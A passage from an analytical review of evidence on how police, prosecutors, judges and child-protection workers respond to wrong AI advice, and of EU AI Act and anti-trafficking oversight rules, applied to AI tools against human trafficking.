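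Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls shown as mandatory and 57% of those shown as mandatory by mistake, so they were evidently more sceptical of the mistaken ones. Some of the calls shown as mandatory by mistake may have warranted investigation for other reasons, and needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from declining others.

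De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as a case for keeping people in control, and the results are evidence against the idea that staff will follow any score they see. They are weaker evidence that workers spotted the mistakes. Workers could look up the same family records the tool was supposed to use, and a worker who relied on them and never looked at the score would also have made decisions closer to the correct score than to the wrong one. The changes after August 2016 show that at least some workers used the score, but not that they compared it with the records and found it wrong.

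Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child's safety, so the researchers also looked at what happened after investigations. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others. Overall, the share of investigations that led to services rose from 18% to 21% after the county introduced the tool. These figures suggest that workers chose well which calls to investigate, but no one knows how many children in the other calls needed help.

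Unlike in Kentucky, racial differences did not grow. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. When an investigation should have been mandatory, workers also did not treat calls differently based on how poor the family's neighbourhood was.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers coped well. They could consult the original call and the county's databases, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave a score without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to read the records.

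A trafficking hotline may lack some of these protections. A caller who reports men sleeping in a shed may not know the owner's name, so there may be no file to check. If Bússola I.A. misreads a tip, its score and summary may both contain the mistake and so seem to confirm each other. Staff who join after a hotline adopts such a tool may never learn to assess a tip without it.

Software used in trafficking investigations will have faults too. A search tool might stop collecting advertisements from one website for a month, or an update might change thousands of scores overnight. Agencies could learn a lot from these faults if they kept a copy of what each investigator saw. They could later run the corrected software on the same cases and, as in Allegheny County, compare the original and corrected results with what the investigator decided.

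## Controlled experiments on AI advice to police, prosecutors and judges

In an experiment with an invented case, researchers can deliberately give participants wrong AI advice, whereas giving wrong scores to a real child-protection hotline would be unethical. They also know which way the evidence points, and can ask other people to decide the same case without the advice. No known experiment of this kind has used trafficking cases. The closest ones concern other police decisions, judgements of guilt and the quality of police reports.

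### Advice that fits an officer's expectations

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers an online task about fleeing suspects. Each officer read up to three crime descriptions (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to wait for the offenders. A mock AI system recommended one of the two.

The researchers had asked police beforehand which place they would expect to be right. Cash-machine robbers usually escape by motorway in a fast car, for example, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. Chance determined whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7:

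| Recommended place | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Other | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers' trust in the advice was about 0.38 points higher when it pointed to the expected place, after adjusting for repeated answers from the same officers. The researchers conclude that officers trust advice only if it confirms what they already think. The averages support the weaker claim that officers trust such advice more, since they rated even the unexpected advice above the middle of the scale.

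The effect on what officers did is also uncertain. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so an extra 0.38 points would correspond to only about 10% higher odds. A group that received no advice could have shown how many officers would choose the motorway anyway, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses.

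Neither place was correct. An officer who knows that robbers use the motorway has good reason to trust advice to wait there, so some of what the researchers call confirmation bias may be experience.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested stereotypes instead of professional knowledge. Their Dutch participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, which the researchers interpreted as a lack of automation bias. But participants could have wrongly followed both sources equally, so the experiment shows only that the algorithm had no more authority than the expert.

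In a second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong when the advice came from a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find it in a third experiment, with civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence might still appear among civil servants at a later time or in a country without such a scandal.

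American participants in an experiment by Green and Chen showed a similar pattern to the Dutch citizens. They were more influenced by predictions of high risk for Black defendants and low risk for white ones, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Researchers could test trafficking investigators in the same way by giving them files that differ only in the worker's nationality.

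### Whether explanations help

Explanations had no significant effect on the Dutch officers' trust, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so explanations could have affected trust as much as the expected location did. The explanations were only a sentence or two long and sometimes included information officers already knew, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

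*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and lay people. The combined version increased the officers' trust but did not improve decisions. None of the versions helped people rely on good advice and doubt bad advice.

Explanations seem to increase trust more readily among citizens than among police officers. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues ran two experiments on police recommendations to the public and found that any form of explanation increased trust. They suggest that people may value the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Officers may respond less because they can compare the advice with their professional knowledge,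 although the two groups also had different tasks.

If an explanation makes people trust all advice more, whether right or wrong, it helps when the tool is reliable and does harm when it isn't. A useful test would be to give prosecutors some Bússola I.A. summaries that contain a mistake and measure whether the explanation helps them find it.

### Wrong advice before or after a first judgement

A common proposal for preventing automation bias is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, few of whom had any background in justice. Each participant judged three criminal cases from seven witness statements that all pointed to either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

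One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, and then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. Participants could answer high, medium or low. Their answers in the third case were:

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
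| Own judgement was correct | 49 (66%) | 28 (37%) |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer at that step | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |
| Chose "medium" at that step | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |

The last row follows from the others, since "medium" was the only remaining answer.

Agudo and colleagues emphasise the first row, where people who judged first did much better. But those people had not yet seen the wrong advice, so the comparison mainly shows that wrong advice misleads people, not that judging first protects the final decision. By the end, 43% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 37% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

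In the group that judged first, at least 17 people gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's rating. Since only ten people in that group gave the AI's answer, at least seven of the 17 moved to "medium". Counting only people who adopted the AI's wrong answer would miss them. In a trafficking unit, a similar shift to "medium" could be enough to leave a strong tip in the queue.

A second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. The figures below are average ratings of guilt that participants gave with no AI rating on screen:

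| Evidence and advice | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Points to innocence, AI wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Points to guilt, AI wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Points to innocence, AI right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Points to guilt, AI right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong advice moved ratings nine or ten points away from the evidence, though the averages stayed on the correct side. Correct advice moved them only two to four points in the correct direction, and neither difference was significant. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the AI would have to be right about 78% of the time for its advice to improve ratings overall. The witness statements here were so clear that correct advice could add little, so the threshold would probably be lower in difficult cases.

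Judging the cases before seeing the AI's ratings again did not help participants correct its mistakes. When participants confirmed or changed the ratings, 31% of those who had judged first were correct in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

Other experiments found more benefit in making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one in which Green and Chen asked people to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People who made estimates both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate were the most accurate. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing ingredients with less carbohydrate coped better with wrong advice if they had made their own choice before seeing it.

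One possible reason for the conflict is that Green and Chen asked participants for a second estimate after they saw the advice, whereas Agudo and colleagues asked theirs to confirm or change the AI's rating, which made that rating the starting point again. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly. A simple test would show investigators their own first answer beside the tool's and randomly vary which one they have to confirm or change.

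Warning people that an AI system makes mistakes may also affect how much they rely on it. Participants in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues knew that a program predicted reoffending correctly 68% of the time, and they seldom changed their first answer after seeing its prediction. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people were less likely to adopt an AI system's bias when they were warned about its mistakes. Agudo and colleagues didn't tell participants how often their system was wrong, because officials who use such systems usually don't know the error rate.

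The researchers contrast their results with RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia. Officials there disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. In the first experiment, only 17% of participants gave the AI's wrong answer. But the Catalan disagreement rate is based partly on cases in which officials would have agreed with the tool anyway, while the experiment's rate is based only on a case in which the AI's advice contradicted obvious evidence.

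### Ranked lists of fingerprints and faces

Software can also give advice by ranking possible matches. When police search a fingerprint database, the software lists similar prints, most similar first, and an examiner compares each with the crime-scene print. Dror and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 such lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the true match.

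The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, even when the true match appeared further down. This is stronger evidence than most vignette studies provide, because the participants were experts doing what looked like their ordinary work, and the researchers knew the right answer.

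Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found a related effect with faces. They asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The volunteers' ratings shifted towards the earlier judgement, whether it supposedly came from a person or a computer. They could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, so they were still looking at the faces, but the earlier judgement changed how much similarity they needed to see before they called a pair a match.

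An analyst who compares a missing girl's photograph with escort advertisements may be subject to both effects. A unit could shuffle the top candidates and hide their scores until the analyst has recorded a view of each. This would take longer, because an analyst with 15 candidates would have to compare them all, while one who trusts the software's order might stop at the second. Shuffling also can't help if the software left the right advertisement off the list.

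### Hiding race from prosecutors

Software can also remove information that might bias a decision. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues (2021) built a program that hides details in police narratives that suggest a suspect's race, so that a prosecutor can decide whether to charge without seeing them. A large American district attorney's office used it for many incoming felony cases.

The program's edits made it hard for readers to guess a suspect's race from the text. Masking did not substantially change charging rates, but the researchers had already found little evidence of racial bias in the office's charging decisions. The result therefore shows that masking is practical, but not that it reduces bias. An office with a known disparity would provide a better test.

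Masking a suspect's race has an advantage over asking officials to correct a tool, because prosecutors can't apply a racial stereotype if they don't know the suspect's race. But masking can't undo bias from earlier stages. If police stopped one group more often, the masked files would still reflect that disparity.

A masking tool would also be harder to use in trafficking cases, where nationality and immigration status can be part of the evidence. A worker may be unable to leave because the employer has threatened to report him to the immigration authorities. In Lugo-Graulich's sample, a description of the provider's ethnicity was among the strongest indicators of trafficking. The tool would have to keep the threat while hiding details that only encourage stereotyping, and someone would have to check whether it did.

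### Police reports drafted by AI

Newer tools draft the documents that later decisions rely on. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers, found no time savings from Axon's Draft One. According to Techdirt, officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, spent so long editing the drafts that it was easier to write the reports themselves.

Techdirt adds that most officers still thought the software made report writing faster, so estimates based on users' impressions should carry little weight. Officers who tried the system described in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) estimated that it saved 22 minutes per report, or 42% of their usual writing time, but nobody timed them against a control group.

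Editing AI drafts takes time, but it can also guard against errors. People in other jobs edit much less. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants who tested AI systems for problems received AI-written drafts of their findings and submitted 150 of 160 unchanged. One said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." Police officers may be more careful because they sign their reports and may have to defend them in court. An agency that wants quicker reports could lose this safeguard if officers save time by checking less.

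Adams and colleagues asked 92 supervisors to review 80 reports from a randomised trial to find out whether they would catch bad ones. Officers had used the AI tool Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation. The supervisors averaged almost 22 years' experience approving reports and did not know which ones involved AI.

Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as significantly less accurate (p = 0.038), but their overall ratings did not differ. The accuracy result is fragile because supervisors rated six aspects of each report, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance. The AI-assisted reports received lower ratings on all six, which Adams and colleagues calculate would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. That figure is probably too low because it treats the six ratings as independent, and a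 supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several aspects.

Despite the lower accuracy ratings, supervisors approved both kinds of report about 22% of the time, and they did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that experienced managers recognise AI-assisted reports as a step backwards. The similar approval rates suggest otherwise, but with only 20 AI-assisted reports, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

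Supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete. The software works only from a transcript, so it leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned. At the farm, a draft might record the foreman saying the men were free to go but omit the padlock on the gate. A prosecutor who read only the report would have a reason to doubt trafficking and wouldn't know anything was missing.

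Hertfordshire police in England tested software that turned recorded video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that these were harder to read than statements written by officers, and that some contained invented details. Invented details could be especially damaging in a trafficking case, because a defence lawyer could attack the victim's credibility if her later testimony differed from the statement.

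### Language models for prosecutors and judges

Some prosecutors already use language models to analyse evidence and draft charging documents. In *Hiding in Plain Sight: An Empirical Study of Prosecutorial Bias in AI Legal Analysis*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo gave a ChatGPT model real police reports about common minor offences and had it write more than 140,000 legal memos. The title refers to prosecutorial bias, although they had expected signs of racial bias.

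The experiment tested the advice in the memos but not its influence on prosecutors, because no prosecutor used the memos to make a decision. The Dutch officers' trust in advice they expected suggests that a prosecutor would find it hard to notice a bias towards prosecution that matched their own leanings. Researchers could measure the influence by giving prosecutors the same police report with a memo for charging, a memo against charging or no memo.

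*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with 31 American federal judges who had decided a simulated war-crimes appeal in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as students had in the same experiment. Sympathy for the defendant did influence the judges.

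The contrast between students and judges is a reason for caution about experiments with lay people. Agudo and colleagues recruited lay people partly because Green and Chen had found that they behave like professionals. They evidently don't in every legal decision, though they may when making some risk estimates.

The contrast also shows that mistakes can be hard to define. Posner and Saran treat sympathy as legally irrelevant, so a judge who overrode GPT-4o out of sympathy would be wrong by their standard, but others might see the same decision as good judgement. Trafficking experiments would face this problem with a foreman who controls other workers but is also unpaid and in debt.

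*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest test of a language model with real judges, a field experiment in Pakistan. The experiment randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law instead of the training. The third received only the general course.

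Judges with the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those with only the general course. They were also more likely to use it to improve or summarise text, and less likely to ask it open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to spot. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases, and the increase at the median level of exposure was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

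The researchers found no sign that quality suffered. Appeals fell slightly, and judges' writing scored slightly higher for quality. But people who can't afford to appeal may accept a wrong judgement, and a language model produced the quality scores, though experts had validated the method. Neither measure shows whether judges would have ruled differently without JudgeGPT.

The results are encouraging for the drafting features in Brazil's second trial, because they suggest such tools can help clear a backlog. The findings in Pakistan and Manchester may differ because the tasks were different. A judge can ask for help with one difficult paragraph, while a patrol officer who receives a whole draft has to check every sentence against what happened. Pakistan's trial courts were also badly short of staff and research support, so the judges had more to gain.

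### What an invented case leaves out

A similar experiment on trafficking would be feasible. Researchers could take closed tips with known outcomes and give investigators correct advice, wrong advice or none. If investigators working alone judged 80% of the files correctly and wrong advice lowered this to 70%, the researchers would need about 290 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four files per investigator, that would take at least 73 investigators per group, and somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Few agencies have that many specialists, so several would have to take part.

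The design of such an experiment could affect how much people rely on the advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models how a judge's response to a prediction can change with the experiment's design. In their second experiment, for example, Agudo and colleagues always made the AI's first rating correct so that participants would gain some confidence in it. Participants who saw an obvious mistake first might have ignored the system from then on.

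AI mistakes would also follow a different pattern in real investigations than in that experiment, where the AI was right in two cases out of three. If only a quarter of a trafficking tool's flags are correct, as in the earlier hypothetical example, investigators may start to dismiss flags too quickly. Training them only to resist wrong advice could then make them miss more victims.

An invented case also gives participants all the evidence they can use. A real investigator can ring the caller back, search another database or visit the farm, and a tool may influence whether she does. A vignette doesn't show which participants would have checked further. The analysts who tested LATIS could consult other databases, so researchers could observe some of this checking.

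Caseload affects whether an inspector questions an AI tool's score. An inspector with 200 tips waiting may accept a low score that she would question if she had only three. Researchers could reproduce some of this pressure by giving participants 40 files and enough time to read only ten properly. They could record which files participants opened as well as what they decided.

The consequences of a decision are harder to imitate in an experiment. A participant who wrongly dismisses an invented tip loses nothing, while a real inspector may worry about leaving possible victims without help, or about a manager who complained after the last wasted trip. The first worry can lead an inspector to follow up a tip and the second to dismiss it, so people aren't necessarily more careful in real cases.

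Most of these experiments also test people alone. In London, police operators who disagreed about a facial recognition alert always chose to intervene, which no test of individual operators would have revealed. A trafficking unit might instead hold back when its members disagree, if sending a task force requires everyone's agreement. Researchers could give the same files to pairs or teams, but they would need many more people, since each group would count as one participant.

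## Laws and oversight bodies, and evidence on whether they work

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the risk of wrong AI advice by requiring a trained person to supervise the tool. The European Union's AI Act (2024) has some of the most detailed rules of this kind. They don't apply to prosecutors in Brazil or police in Britain and the United States, where researchers have studied most of the trafficking tools. However, companies from those countries must follow the rules if they sell to police in the EU.

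### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design tools that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is whoever develops a tool or has it developed. Overseers must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the agency that uses the tool to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

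These duties set conditions for oversight, but Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. An agency could train its inspectors, give them an override button, and comply even if they never caught a wrong score. Awareness may not be enough either, since the facial recognition operators in South Wales still read out similarity scores after being trained to ignore them.

Agencies must also keep a high-risk tool's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Trafficking cases often take more than a year, so an agency that kept the logs for only six months could delete them before the case reached court.

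### Which trafficking tools are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. For law enforcement, they include assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during an investigation. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as behaviour or movements. The list fits some trafficking tools better than others:

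| Use | Probable status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring whether a particular person is at risk of being trafficked | High-risk |
| Ranking people in advertisements by their behaviour or movements | High-risk, as profiling |
| Scoring a tip about a workplace | Unclear |
| Summarising a tip or tidying a draft | Often outside the high-risk class |
| Finding charcoal kilns in satellite images | Probably outside the high-risk class |

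A tip score is hard to classify because a provider could argue that it ranks workplaces rather than people, or that the men on the farm are already victims and so aren't at risk of "becoming" victims. A labour inspectorate counts as a law enforcement authority only if national law gives it a role in dealing with crime, so two countries could treat the same software differently.

The EU AI Act exempts a tool on its high-risk list if the tool poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence decisions. Tools that profile people can't be exempted. Providers assess for themselves whether a tool qualifies, and must document their reasoning. Few have measured their tool's influence on decisions, which is easy to underestimate. In Kentucky, a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even when it gave them no new information about the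 defendant.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. As of December 2026, police forces therefore don't yet have to comply with Article 14. Tools already on the market or in use by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the language model inside a tool, as the developers of Bússola I.A. did, might count as a significant change.

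The EU's older *Law Enforcement Directive* (2016) partly fills the gap by restricting decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. It has little effect on most trafficking tools, because an investigator formally makes the decision even if she accepts every score.

### Live facial recognition to search for victims

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions, two of which cover trafficking. One lets police search for specific victims of trafficking, abduction or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. The other lets them search for suspects in listed serious crimes, including trafficking.

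The exceptions take effect only in countries that pass a law allowing them. Police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval and apply within 24 hours, but if the application fails they must stop and delete the data. They also can't make a decision with harmful legal consequences for someone based on the match alone.

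A search for a single victim will usually produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people at a railway station for one missing girl, and the software wrongly flags one face in 10,000. Police will get about five false alerts and, at best, one real one. If officers accept 40% of false alerts, as in the earlier example, they will stop two innocent people.

For this kind of system, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. As before, two independent officers would both accept only 16% of false alerts, or fewer than one of the five. But if the second officer knew the first officer's answer and agreed with it nine times out of ten, they would both accept 36%, and the second check would add very little. Countries can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement where they consider it disproportionate. The rule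 is also among the postponed duties, so the exception for victim searches is available before the rule that would make those searches safer takes effect.

Article 5 also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet. This ban has no exception for trafficking. A company that copied every photograph from an escort website to match against missing-person records might break this rule, depending on whether a court considered the collection targeted.

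Some people who work against trafficking see such restrictions as a drawback. Panellists at a conference described by COMECE, which represents Catholic bishops to the EU, said that AI could help rescue victims but that EU privacy law sets clear limits on police use. A rule that delays a search could harm a victim, and a false match could harm a passer-by. No known study has measured how often either happens under the Act.

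### Recommendations from anti-trafficking bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, monitors trafficking policy through a group of independent experts called GRETA. In September 2026, GRETA and the Council of the Baltic Sea States (CBSS) published a joint policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trafficking*. According to CBSS, it covers the opportunities AI creates for criminals and the AI tools that can be used against them.

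The Council of Europe's news page *GRETA holds its 58th plenary meeting* (2026) includes an announcement of a brief on AI in anti-trafficking work. The announcement lists uses of AI by anti-trafficking staff, including identifying victims and perpetrators by facial recognition, advising victims, and gathering and analysing information during investigations. It names over-reliance on AI's conclusions, discrimination and breaches of privacy as risks. The brief recommends basing the use of AI on six principles: human oversight, accountability, professional responsibility, fair treatment without discrimination, privacy and security, and openness about how a system reaches its results.

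An agency that tried to follow all six would have to choose between some of them. To check a score, a supervisor may need the worker's name, photograph and immigration history. The charity whose chatbot keeps no record of its users protects them, but this also makes such checks impossible. Explanations can also weaken oversight if they raise trust without improving decisions, as one kind of explanation did among retired police officers.

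The announcement cites no study of investigators' decisions. According to the announcement, the brief draws on a 2025 conference and on sources from international organisations, governments and academia. The Council of Europe's *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Combating Trafficking in Human Beings* (2025) describes one of the conference's workshops, a 90-minute discussion among about 20 people from government, charities, technology companies and universities. Thao Do-Ngoc led the workshop and later co-wrote the interview study of people working on anti-trafficking AI. A discussion like this can show that practitioners worry about over-reliance, but not how common over-reliance is.

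GRETA also assesses how individual countries use technology. In its 2026 report on the United Kingdom, it praised the use of specialised web crawlers and digital tools to detect trafficking and gather evidence, according to PILA's *GRETA Welcomes UK Anti-Trafficking Measures but Calls for Further Reform* (2026). It also called for more resources and better coordination between agencies. PILA does not give figures for how many victims the crawlers helped police find or how many sex workers police visited because of them. GRETA sends governments questionnaires before its evaluation visits, so it could ask for both figures.

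The Council of Europe also has a general treaty on AI, whose principles include transparency, oversight and accountability. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't sort systems into risk levels. The article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that this comes from the treaty's more abstract wording and doesn't necessarily make its obligations weaker. But a labour inspectorate would find much less in the treaty than in the AI Act about what a supervisor has to do.

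The UN Office on Drugs and Crime published its *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons 2026* on 30 November. Press accounts of the report focus on how criminals use technology. For example, the Straits Times' *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026) describes traffickers using AI and deepfakes to recruit and manipulate victims. That article and the accounts by UN News and the Chinese news agency Xinhua don't mention investigators' use of AI or evidence on how it affects their decisions. In Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026), the office's director, Monica Juma, calls for specialised digital training and closer cooperation with private companies.

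According to the report, trafficking convictions rose by 24% worldwide between 2022 and 2024, while the number of detected victims stayed about the same. UNODC takes the rise as a sign that authorities have become better at detecting and prosecuting cases. AI may have contributed in some places, but the press accounts don't link the rise to AI, and the figure can't establish a link. Many of the 2024 convictions probably came from investigations that began years earlier, and courts may also have been clearing cases that the pandemic had delayed.

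### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that people usually can't tell good algorithmic advice from bad, although rules like Article 14 assume they can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others said officials must keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, all three approaches depend on the same false assumption.

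He then argues that such policies can make matters worse. A government that knows an algorithm is unreliable may adopt it anyway because a person will check the results. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. In the interviews with people who build and use trafficking tools, several expected someone else to do the checking, which suggests how this could happen.

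Green's first argument is too strong as a general rule. When child-protection workers in Allegheny County saw wrong scores, they often decided in line with the correct scores instead, though they could consult family records and already knew the job. The argument fits better where the overseer has nothing else to consult, as when a prosecutor has only a two-line tip and a summary made from it.

Green's second argument is harder to test. A test would need evidence that agencies adopt worse tools when a law requires human oversight than when it doesn't, and Green relies mainly on reasoning and examples. A procurement official who expects inspectors to catch errors could plausibly ask fewer questions about accuracy, but the same official might also buy the tool if no law required oversight.

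Green proposes to move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether the agency could go ahead. The Brazilian trials could provide part of such a justification, though their registered outcomes don't show whether prosecutors catch the tool's mistakes. Under this proposal, the labour prosecutors would have needed evidence before the tool's launch in October 2023, a year before the first trial began. That requirement could have delayed the tool even if it was finding victims, or prevented its use if it was missing them.

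### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether professional overseers correct a biased AI system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an ordinary AI system that discriminated by gender or one programmed to be fair.

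The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some effect. Replacing the system therefore reduced bias more than human oversight did.

The researchers then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops with AI fairness experts and policymakers. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews pointed to a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation. An inspector under pressure to clear a backlog might similarly put speed first unless managers had told her what to look for.

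Trafficking work differs from hiring and lending in many ways, but an investigator would find discrimination no easier to spot. Suppose a tool wrongly gives low scores to 30% of genuine tips about migrant workers and 20% of genuine tips about citizens. An investigator who reads ten of each will see, on average, three wrong scores for migrant workers and two for citizens. Even if she recognises all five mistakes, she can't tell from them that the tool is biased. An agency would need nearly 300 genuine tips in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A careful investigator reading one file at a time can't detect it, but a central office with access to all the files might.

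Agencies could also test whether their staff catch individual errors. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A trafficking unit could mix closed tips with deliberately wrong scores into an inspector's queue and reveal each one as soon as she decided, before anyone sent a team. If staff caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the agency could estimate their detection rate at 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. This would be much better evidence of how well oversight works than a training certificate, although staff who knew about the tests might be more alert than usual.

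### A court case about facial recognition in Wales

Oversight rules can help even when the person using an AI tool makes a mistake, because the rules create duties that outsiders can enforce. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff while he was there. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully.

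The judges found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its data protection assessment was also inadequate. The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to consider equality required. The force pointed out that officers always checked a match before acting, but the court held that this safeguard did not satisfy the duty.

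South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their software. The laboratory reported in 2023 that false matches varied between racial groups at low threshold settings, but the differences were not statistically significant at the settings it recommended. Operators could not have discovered this by comparing pairs of faces. The ruling was probably not the only reason for the test, but the legal duty gave the forces a strong reason to have evidence about bias before they continued using the software.

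Bridges could sue because he saw the cameras, but a worker whose tip received a low score would see no change in his situation. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk tools, but to use it the worker would need to know that someone had made a decision about him. The Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority that supervises such tools, so a charity could complain on his behalf. The charity might struggle to find out which tools exist, though, because police register theirs in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see.

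A regulator with the power to inspect a tool's records could compare the scores with the outcomes of later cases and find that the tool regularly ranked domestic workers too low, even if no domestic worker had complained.

### The West Midlands ethics committee

Some police forces ask outsiders to examine a tool before officers use it. In the West Midlands, an English region that includes Birmingham, the police force and the elected police commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its independent members review proposals from the force's data scientists and can support a proposal, ask for changes or advise against it. The chief constable doesn't have to follow the advice, but the committee publishes its papers and minutes.

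The committee's best-known case concerned software meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. According to *A British AI Tool to Predict Violent Crime Is Too Flawed to Use*, a *Wired* article by Burgess (2020) that drew on the committee's documents, the developers initially reported accuracy of up to 75%. They then found a coding error in the training data, and accuracy fell below 20% once they accounted for it. The committee unanimously refused to support the project in its existing form.

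Journalists could report the failure because the committee had published the documents. The committee may not have protected anyone from a bad tool, since the developers found the error themselves and might have abandoned the project anyway. A better test of the committee would be a serious flaw that the developers had missed or played down.

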